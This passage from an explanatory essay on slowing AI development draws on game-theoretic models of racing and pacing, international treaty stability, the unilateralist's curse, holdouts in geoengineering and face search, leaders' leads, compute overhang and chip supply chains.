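|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 5% a year |
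| Between the two thresholds | Racing or pacing | 5 to 15% a year |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only | Above 15% a year |

The lower threshold is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard rate is below this, both firms make more money by racing and have no reason to agree to pace. The upper threshold is the growth a firm would give up by slowing down while its rival raced. If the hazard rate is above this, slowing down is worthwhile for a firm even if its rival never does. Between the two thresholds, both firms prefer to pace together, but each will race if it expects the other to.

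Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because the firms then give up less growth by pacing themselves. If safety research moves at 80 percent of top speed, the thresholds in the example fall to 2 and 6 percent a year. A more dangerous technology also favours pacing. If the danger keeps growing as the firms get further ahead of safety, patience favours pacing too, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later dangers of a race.

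Pacing becomes harder if the firms have already passed the safe level. A leader slightly above it may pause until safety catches up, but if safety is far behind, the leader races on because waiting would mean giving up too much growth. The thresholds also reflect only profits, since a disaster costs these firms nothing but their future income. The firms in the example would accept a 4 percent chance of disaster each year, which the public would surely find intolerable. Firms that cared about other people's losses would pace at lower levels of danger.

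### Progress behind closed doors

AI companies often have better models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly switches to full speed can build a lead throughout the lag, before its rival responds. It then keeps that lead even if the rival races too.

The firms can still deter each other by threatening to race for ever if they discover a breach. In the middle range of danger, this works only if the lag is short enough. Continuing the example, with a discount rate of 15 percent a year:

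| Hazard rate above the safe level | Longest lag at which the firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 6 months |
| 6% a year | 1 year |
| 8% a year | 3.1 years |
| 10% a year | 5.8 years |

Firms will keep pacing despite any lag if the danger is high enough, but even full openness won't get them to pace if it is below the lower threshold. In the example, a lag like the 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release would break the pact only if the hazard rate was between 5 and about 5.6 percent a year. Secrecy therefore seems to matter most when the firms are nearly indifferent between racing and pacing. The model may understate the problem, though, because in it a hidden system does no harm and speeds up nobody's research until its owner deploys it.

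Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, work inside the company and report on its unreleased models. Openness helps because a rival that sees a breach can respond. In the one-shot races that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, by contrast, knowing that a rival was close only made a leader cut corners.

### Agreements among many

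The more parties there are, the less each one's restraint influences whether the others keep theirs. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) worked out how this affects treaties between states. Nobody can force a state to sign, so such a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that its members want to stay in it. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) defines the usual test. An agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

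Suppose that a party loses *c* by holding back, but its restraint gives every party, itself included, a benefit of *b*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 0.3, a party that holds back alone has a net loss of 0.7. Three that hold back together still have a net loss of 0.1 each, but four have a net gain of 0.2 each. If one of the four left, the other three would do better to stop holding back too, and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.2 to zero, so it stays. A fifth party has no reason to join, because it gains 1.2 from the other four's restraint if it stays out and only 0.5 (1.5 minus 1) if it joins.

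The stable group is the smallest whole number above *c*/*b*, which is four here, however many parties there are.

| | 5 parties | 50 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 4 | 4 |
| Gain to each member | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gain to each outsider | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gain to each party if all held back | 0.5 | 14 |
| Share of the possible total gain achieved | 80% | 8% |

Barrett argues that the fifty parties could not do better by threatening to abandon the whole agreement if anyone left. In the theory of repeated games, the threat could work if the parties were patient, but diplomats can always meet again and renegotiate. If one party left, the other forty-nine would each lose 13.7 by carrying out the threat, and they would surely find a reason not to. Only a small group can punish a deserter without losing more than it is willing to accept.

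A larger benefit makes the stable group smaller. If *b* doubles to 0.6, two parties gain by holding back together, and everyone else can leave it to them. Barrett concludes that states cooperate least when they have the most to gain. At the other extreme, with a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, all 150 parties would hold back, but each would be better off by only 1.

This is a model of a prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't apply where each party would stop once the others had. Barrett also warns against extending it from states to companies in one country, which can sign a contract and have a court enforce it. Unlike two governments, five American developers with permission to make such a contract would not have to rely on self-interest to keep it.

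### Clauses and penalties that change the game

Many treaties have a *minimum-participation clause*, which means they take effect only when a certain number of countries have joined. Suppose that in the example with fifty parties, the treaty requires all fifty. A party that refuses then gets nothing instead of 14, so every party signs. But if forty-nine had signed and one refused, the forty-nine would each gain 13.7 by going ahead without it, and the fiftieth party knows this. The clause works reliably only if the parties would rather have no treaty than one with fewer members than the minimum, and in the example that is true only when the minimum is four.

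If the parties can bind themselves to the clause, they can do better. In *Consensus Treaties*, Barrett (2002) weakens the usual assumption about rationality and finds that countries will often gain by negotiating a treaty that depends on everyone taking part.

A trade penalty makes staying outside the treaty less attractive. Suppose each member restricts its trade with outsiders, so that an outsider loses 0.1 per member. Before the penalty, a party gains 0.7 by staying out, so it joins once there are more than seven members. With four members, the penalty is only 0.4 and nobody else joins. The treaty can overcome this with a clause that postpones both the restraint and the penalties until eight parties have signed. A party then loses nothing by signing early, and once the eighth has signed, all the others want to join.

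The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which everyone joins and another in which nobody does. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) likewise conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a shared goal produces, at best, a coordination game. This is still an improvement, because the international system is, in Barrett's (2016) view, very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer includes such a trade restriction.

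The sums above leave out what the members lose by giving up trade. Eight members that cut off forty-two outsiders might hurt themselves more than anyone else. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may be neither credible nor legitimate. Such restrictions are most convincing when the members control something that outsiders badly need.

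### What inspectors would have to check

Barrett found that a treaty strong enough to stop members from leaving also stops them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. But in this model, all members can see what the others do. A state that cheats on an AI agreement, instead of announcing that it is leaving, may have a year's start before anyone notices.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. They estimate that an American pause alone would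 last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The coalition would therefore have to bring in or hold back every other country.

The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1 and a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Developers using between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and would have to accept monitoring. The treaty would not restrict training below 10²².

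To enforce these limits, inspectors would first have to find the chips. New ones are fairly easy to track, because only a few companies can make them. To find chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, measurements of electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Voluntary registration would not be enough, because each side would assume that the other was hiding chips. Their plan would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need around four years to reach the upper limit but could pass the lower one in about two weeks.

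Inspectors would next have to check whether the chips were running existing models, which would be legal, or training large new ones, which would not. Both use the same hardware. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the data centres. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the monitoring, but they do not yet exist in a form that rival governments would trust. Inspections could also expose commercial and military secrets, so even an honest government would have a reason to resist them.

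Finally, the coalition would have to check research, the part of the plan that Scher and colleagues like least. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, one chip could do more than 16 can do today, and eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation on its own. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable, and the coalition would check the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Research is much harder to detect than a data centre, but Scher and colleagues think checking the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

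Checking that developers had slowed down would probably be harder than checking that they had stopped. A single forbidden training run would breach a halt. To verify a slowdown, inspectors would have to judge how capable the unreleased models were and how quickly they were improving, and the parties would have to agree on how to measure both.

A pause that leaves the chips in place is also easy to reverse. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want people to keep using existing AI. They rely on inspectors to spot a breakout and on the coalition to respond, first with sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting the project. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would be much closer to the permanent stop in *Racing to Ruin* and would answer much of Aschenbrenner's objection,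 but people would have to give up the AI they already use.

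## How one holdout can undo a restraint

Developers in a race keep going because each hopes to gain or fears falling behind. But if one developer acting alone can break a restraint, it can fail even when nobody is racing and everyone means well.

Suppose several developers could each publish the same dangerous discovery, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of deciding to. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95^*n*.

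| Developers | Chance that somebody publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Persuasion can leave most of the risk in place. If each of the fifty developers becomes half as likely to publish, the chance that at least one does is still 72 percent. The risk also grows over time. If five developers reconsider independently every year, the chance that at least one publishes within ten years is again 92 percent. Real decisions are not fully independent, because developers read the same evidence and follow one another's example. If all fifty always decided alike, the chance of publication would be only 5 percent.

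### The unilateralist's curse

The *unilateralist's curse* is the tendency of a group to do harmful things when any member can act without the others' consent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group in which each person wants to act only if the act would be good for everyone. Their estimates of the act's value are right on average, but the most optimistic person decides whether it happens, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Economists call the same problem at auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

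Suppose the act is worth −1, and people's errors in estimating its value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. If any of four people can act, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent, even though nobody is selfish or biased towards acting.

Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, as many others could have done. He expected them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that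 he had overestimated the German threat. One scientist was also enough to produce the gene-edited babies of 2018.

The curse works in reverse when any one member can block an act. If a treaty needs all fifty governments to sign, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one refuses is 92 percent.

### Remedies, and what they cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. Sharing evidence and arguments may settle the disagreement, but this is awkward when they disagree about whether to reveal the evidence.

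People who cannot talk to each other can still correct for the curse. They can each ask what the act is probably worth, assuming everyone else has decided against it. When acts are as likely to be good as bad, the best rule for four people in the model is to act only on an estimate above 1, rather than above 0. For the harmful act in the example, this cuts the chance that someone carries it out from 50 to 9 percent. An equally beneficial act, worth +1, would still go ahead 94 percent of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that not every group suffers from the curse, because it depends on how the members reason.

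People can also keep their own opinion but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote. If five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of favouring a harmful act, and any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one favours it is about 23 percent. If the act needs a majority vote, the chance that enough of them favour it is about 0.1 percent.

However, a vote can block good acts too. Suppose each of five people has only a 30 percent chance of recognising that an act is good. Somebody will do it 83 percent of the time if each can act alone, but only 16 percent of the time if they need a majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most of the officials with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that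 the effect of letting people act alone is mostly good.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who did damage. A vote could also include outsiders affected by the decision, who might have backed Ellsberg. If people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have done some good by offsetting that deference, but that would not make it harmless now.

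In practice, the remedies need the cooperation of whoever is most eager to act. A developer who wants the profits has no reason to imagine a vote and abide by the result. Deferring to national law doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the most permissive country then decides for all the others.

### The free driver

Sharing evidence will not settle a disagreement between countries that want different things. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). A free rider leaves others to pay for something expensive that everyone wants, whereas a *free driver* can provide something so cheaply that the free driver chooses the amount for everyone, including those who want less or none.

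Weitzman's example is *solar geoengineering*, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere to block about 1 percent of sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this and cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C over the next year or two. Weitzman cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year to offset the warming projected for this century, far less than the cost of cutting emissions.

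Suppose five countries with equal populations would like 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 tenths of a degree of cooling. If each can add particles but none can remove them, the world gets 4. Weitzman suggests treating too much cooling as three times as bad as too little. The total loss, added up over the five countries, is then:

| Cooling, in tenths of a degree | Total loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 |
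| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 30 |

The country that wants the most geoengineering gets the level it wants, and the total loss is three times what it would be with no geoengineering. Weitzman proposes a vote in which raising the level requires the support of three-quarters of the world's population and lowering it requires only a quarter. Four of the five countries would vote to go from 0 to 1, but only three would vote to go from 1 to 2, so the level stays at 1, where the total loss is smallest. He proves that such a rule gives the best level whenever losses take this simple form. He concedes that the proposal is almost surely naive, since states have rarely accepted international votes as binding.

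### Who could cool the planet

Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, conclude that only ten states could manage a programme that cools the planet by 1°C by the middle of the century. It would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft. This makes it look less likely that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could put up a sunshade if nobody opposed it, as Weitzman thought. Only the United States and China could run the programme against strong opposition from other countries. If each capable state had a 5 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be 40 percent with ten states but only 10 percent with two.

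Cooling only the poles would also be expensive to start. Wake Smith estimated that airports alone would initially require about $15 billion, according to Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024). Large numbers of small balloons might remove the need for aircraft and airports. Reynolds and Wagner's *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* explores whether private groups could cool the planet this way, but nobody has done it on a significant scale.

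### Cancelled experiments and start-ups

Several research groups gave up much smaller plans. In 2012 a British project called SPICE cancelled a test that would have sprayed water from a hose attached to a balloon. Harvard's SCoPEx project wanted to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust to measure how it behaved. In 2021 it called off a flight in Sweden meant only to test the equipment, after objections from the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped an experiment that sprayed sea salt to study how to brighten clouds. In Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), Katharine Ricke, who researches geoengineering, says the public's anxiety about such experiments is well founded, because people worry about "what they will lead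 to next".

In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide from Mexico without official permission. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, and the company moved its launches to the United States, where it sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that the company had 13 months of cash left by December 2026. Its first balloons carried a few grams of gas each, whereas the Pinatubo eruption released about 15 million tonnes. Make Sunsets broke the informal rule against releasing particles, but the restraint on releasing enough to cool the planet survived.

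A better-funded company, Stardust, may put more pressure on that restraint. It has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Its business depends on a government deciding to buy, so it could help a free driver without becoming one itself.

Attitudes among researchers are changing too. A few years ago, hundreds of them signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of the field. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit on deliberate climate intervention in Reykjavik, though they remained divided over money, governance and use, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Kelkar's *Weather sovereignty* (2026) describes Washington and Beijing as starting to treat the subject as a matter of national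 security. That matters more than any balloon launch, because they are the two governments that could act over others' objections. Kushnir's *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) notes that, as of December 2026, the world had not decided whether to use the technology.

### Face search

Small companies were more successful at breaking a restraint on face search, which identifies a stranger by comparing a photograph with pictures from the internet. In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, said the company was unlikely to build a database of faces because doing so would cross "the creepy line". He added that "some company" would cross it, according to Newser's *Google* (2011). Later that month he said of face search at another conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe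 what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* Facebook also developed a face search tool and kept it from the public.

Schmidt was right about the other company. In 2019 Kashmir Hill, a reporter at *The New York Times*, discovered Clearview AI, a start-up that had collected about 3 billion pictures of faces from the internet and was selling searches to the police. By early 2020 more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using it, according to company figures cited in Hornyak's review of Hill's book. Its main founder, Hoan Ton-That, had previously made phone games and an app called Trump Hair. Hill said at the University of Virginia's law school that freely available software had made it possible for him to move from those apps to facial recognition. She called Clearview's advantage "ethical arbitrage", meaning that it was willing to release what others would not.

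Two programmers in Poland developed PimEyes, which went further by opening face search to the public. Anyone could upload a photograph, and subscribers who paid about $30 a month could see where the matching pictures were. The site told users to search only for themselves but had no technical way to enforce this.

The large companies' restraint probably accounts for only some of the roughly eight years between Schmidt's announcement and Hill's discovery of Clearview. According to the Star Tribune, Schmidt told an audience in Minnesota that Google's early system had a 50 percent chance of identifying a person from a frontal photograph if at least 13 pictures of that person were online. Over those eight years, face recognition improved a great deal and people put many more photographs online, so a Google product released in 2011 would have worked less well than Clearview's.

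The restraint may have delayed use by the general public for longer, because Clearview sold mainly to the police and PimEyes had a much smaller database. Allyn reports in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* that most observers expect the large companies to follow eventually, so even that delay may not last. Those companies had also kept chatbots in their laboratories for years before OpenAI, then a much smaller company, released ChatGPT.

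### What the courts changed

American courts have limited who can buy access to Clearview's database more than they have limited the database itself. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing not to sell most private businesses access to the database. In March 2025 a judge approved a separate settlement that gave the people in the database a 23 percent stake in the company. By then the database held more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review. Plaintiffs accept shares when a company cannot pay damages in cash. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls such companies "functionally judgment-proof".

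An appeals court threw out that settlement in July 2026 because of a procedural flaw. In the opinion, Judge Hamilton (2026) found no inherent problem with a deal that let Clearview go on collecting images of faces. Clearview's customers include American immigration authorities.

British regulators fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulators had no power over the company, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). By then, the regulators had spent more than four years establishing whether the law applied to Clearview.

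### When one holdout does not matter

A holdout is harmless if it cannot do enough on its own to undo the restraint. Make Sunsets, for example, could not cool the planet with balloons. Face recognition required less scale, and a small start-up could search billions of faces. Publishing a secret requires even fewer resources. In the late 1970s, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions, which probably only four governments had known, and printed it. The need for scale can also disappear as costs fall, so it may protect a restraint only for a while.

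A holdout matters less if others can undo what it does. The particles from a short trial of solar geoengineering would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. But stopping a programme that had masked decades of warming would be dangerous because that warming would return quickly, an effect researchers call *termination shock*. CleanTechnica (2026) warns that such a programme might have to run for a century or more, so other countries would have to object early. Even an easily reversed act can lead to a damaging struggle if one side keeps repeating it after another reverses it.

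The threat of punishment best deters large companies with reputations and assets to protect, which are often the ones already holding back. The company that breaks a restraint is likely to be small, short of cash or based somewhere else. Hill said that PimEyes had its headquarters in the United Arab Emirates, its legal services in the Caribbean and its founder in Georgia, which made it difficult to regulate.

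Taking away something the holdout needs may work better than fining it. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues an order to delete data could end its business. The company could survive without British customers, but it would have nothing to sell without its database.

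## What a few leaders or suppliers can control

Most developers cannot delay a technology by holding back, because others carry on. A leader that holds back can delay it for as long as its lead lasts. Suppliers of something that every developer needs can slow down even developers who do not want to stop.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *f* of full speed, while its followers keep working at full speed and do all their own research. Every month they gain 1 − *f* months on the leader, so they catch up after

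*L*/(1 − *f*) months.

If the lead is six months and the leader works at half speed, the followers catch up after twelve months. By then the leader has made six months of progress instead of twelve, so the frontier is six months behind where it would have been. The followers then push the frontier forward at full speed, and the delay stays at six months.

| Leader's speed | Followers catch up after | Delay to the frontier by then |
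|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 6 months |
| Nine-tenths | 60 months | 6 months |

The frontier is delayed by *L* months whatever *f* is. The leader can choose only when to use up its lead and how much of it to keep. For example, if it worked at half speed for eight months and then returned to full speed, it would have delayed the frontier by four months and would still be two months ahead.

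A lead lasts longer if the followers have been copying. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much of its progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for this. The follower's own research advances at a steady speed, *a*, and copying closes a fraction δ of the gap every month. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower draws level after

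ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

A follower might be six months behind the leader, keep pace with it and get four-fifths of its progress from copying. Its own research then runs at a fifth of the leader's speed, and copying closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to draw level instead of the six it would need at its earlier pace. If the leader also stopped all copying on the day it halted, the follower would need 30 months.

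A leader that slows down without halting may keep its lead indefinitely. At half speed, the lead in this example shrinks from six months' worth of progress to a little over two months' worth and stays there. The follower overtakes only if the leader drops below a fifth of full speed, so the delay to the frontier can grow far beyond six months. Gan also applies the idea to the takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The leading country could cut capability research from 50 percent of its compute to less than 1 percent, lengthen the period to nearly 47 months and still end it level with its rival.

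Nobody has measured how much the followers copy. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so his results don't confirm those estimates. If China needs a year to catch up, a lead of eight months implies that copying supplies 58 percent of its progress, and a lead of four months implies 94 percent. The calculation also suits a country better than a company, because the leading American companies probably depend much less on copying one another. In Gan's model of three equal developers, one developer slowing down alone delayed the frontier by only about two months.

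### What a leader can do with the time

The obvious use of a lead is safety research. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that export controls might give the United States a two-year lead over China, and that it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make AI safe, though he allowed that the plan might be futile. By September 2026 he wanted more time, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones.

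How much a year of delay helps depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through an example in which a regulator limits the monthly risk of catastrophe. The last model of the takeoff period would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. With all compute devoted to safety, that takes about 17 months. The leader has 30 months before a rival catches up, of which development at full speed takes 18, leaving 12 for delay. If safety research were half as productive, it would need 34 months, and no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline. If safety research achieved nothing, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would delay the end of the takeoff period by a year and raise the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points,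 because the exposure would last longer.

Researchers also disagree about when a leading developer should use its lead to slow down. *How to think about slowing AI* advises leading laboratories to save their lead until their systems are close to being dangerous, since a laboratory that has used it up cannot slow down later. The AI Futures Project agrees that a month of delay is worth more later, partly because more capable AI can help with the safety work. But a government that plans to wait may change its mind or fail to notice when it is time to slow down. A rival may also be dangerously close by then. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, rules that concentrate the delay near the end make the leading country's own AI safer but raise the total risk, because the follower can catch up when both have very capable systems.

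A leader can also withhold its designs from followers that would copy them. The AI Futures Project adds that if security is poor but improving, the United States might gain a larger lead by slowing down than by racing to build something that spies could steal immediately. But a leader wants its rivals to use its safety findings. The Project would require companies to publish the safety research they do with a set share of their compute, except for details such as code that reveals a model's design.

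Other companies may copy a leader's standards as well as its products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the company in front has the most influence of this kind, and that being in front also speeds up the field. He may be right about practices with little downside, but a rival has less reason to copy a slowdown, which could make it fall behind.

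That is why leaders who want to slow down ask for rules that bind everyone. Amodei wants a law limiting how fast AI can improve itself. He hopes to encourage one by having Anthropic act first, as when it put off training its next model in November 2026.

### Handing the lead to someone worse

*How to think about slowing AI* argues that it is bad for a safety-conscious leading laboratory to slow down alone, because the technology would arrive only slightly later and the laboratory would have no say in how others built the most dangerous systems. US officials make the same argument about countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

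A reader of *How to think about slowing AI* replied that this argument ignores how people outside the laboratories would react. A leading laboratory that shut itself down would show that it meant its warnings, and politicians might respond unpredictably. The reader also doubted that other developers would always carry on, and thought the field might have neglected large language models for years without OpenAI's bet on them. That may be true of the early days, but it is hard to believe that the field would neglect them today, when many companies are making the same bet.

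China may be less eager to race than the Treasury assumes. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy rather than to achieve AGI. But Chinese companies may have other goals, and the government's goals could change if it saw a chance to take the lead.

The leading country may also gain a great deal by slowing down alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80 percent if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29 percent, and a pause by both lowers it to 27 percent. But Gan assumes that whoever finishes first also ends the danger from the other's project. If each project instead stays dangerous until it is complete, even a two-year pause by both countries leaves the chance at 79 percent.

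### Computing power that piles up

Chips may keep improving while developers hold back. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* describes a hypothetical five-year ban on progress in AI, after which developers could suddenly train much larger models. An *overhang* is the unused capacity that would make this possible. One reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* gave the example of a three-year pause with three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. After the pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power as before.

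The worry is based on reasoning rather than experience, since the search for examples in other technologies found none. Much depends on how fast a laboratory would progress once work resumes. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether it would only return to its old rate or catch up to where it would have been without the pause.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. If a developer pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff period, Gan's formula implies that it finishes after about 23 months, compared with 30 without the extra compute. The developer regains nearly seven of the twelve months it gave up by completing 18 months of development in about 11.

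*Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that people often confuse the claim that a pause does harm with the claim that it helps less than its length suggests. Gan's example supports the second, weaker claim. Even if safety researchers learned nothing during that early pause, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because the developer would later spend less time at each dangerous level. A pause that began after month 13 would raise the chance. Both results assume that an advance is no more dangerous when developers make it quickly. If haste does add danger, catching up could make even an early pause harmful.

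A developer doesn't have to use all the compute that accumulates during a pause. After a year's pause, it could follow its original path exactly by giving capability research an eighth of its compute instead of half. A regulator could require this, but nobody could if the pause ended because an agreement had collapsed. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave so much compute unused that progress would be extremely fast if the agreement broke down, and has proposed that the parties be able to destroy one another's chips.

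Growing compute can also cause an agreement to pause AI development to break down. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it could catch up with the leader in 12 months. If it resumed after one year, it could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months. The leader therefore has less time to detect a breach and respond, so the two sides must pay for more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after about 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring would extend that to 32 months, while doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start.

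*AI pause will likely backfire* adds that a pause would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on old models and drive other research to countries with looser rules. Amodei's claim that researchers can still learn plenty from today's models weakens the first point. The risk that research will move abroad is a reason to control chips as well as companies.

### Rules that suit the leader

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic, the company asking for a slowdown, is winning the race. It was preparing to go public and had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself.

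A slowdown can protect a leader, depending on how lawmakers write the rule. Suppose a law halves every developer's speed. A follower that was six months behind now needs a year to reach the leader's present level, so the law has doubled the lead. If the law instead caps capability at a certain level, followers can keep working until they reach it, and the lead disappears. A leader that supports only the first kind of rule deserves more suspicion than one that would accept the second.

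Amodei's plan also includes requirements that would be inconvenient for Anthropic, such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company. A leader can also profit from a rule that the public needs anyway. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, an industry with fewer firms would race less, but that argument is risky to accept from a firm that expects to be one of the remaining firms.

Foreign governments have more reason to be suspicious. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). When a proposal to slow down together comes with a demand to cut off China's chip supply, China can't easily tell it from a plan to stay ahead.

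### Many developers, few suppliers

A *scarce input* is something the technology needs and only a few suppliers can provide. Governments have long tried to control nuclear weapons by controlling the materials used to make them. In AI, the scarce input is advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon with light. TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch company, for the machines that print the finest patterns. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML is their only supplier.

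AI can have many developers but few chip suppliers because using a chip is far easier than making one. A new laboratory can buy or rent chips within months, but a new chipmaker would need a factory costing tens of billions of dollars and skills that TSMC's engineers took decades to acquire. It would also still depend on ASML.

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that in late 2025 Nvidia's chips provided 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, Google's 18 percent and Amazon's 11 percent. Production is even more concentrated, because TSMC makes chips for all three companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* reports that TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies, which gives Washington influence over the Taiwanese company.

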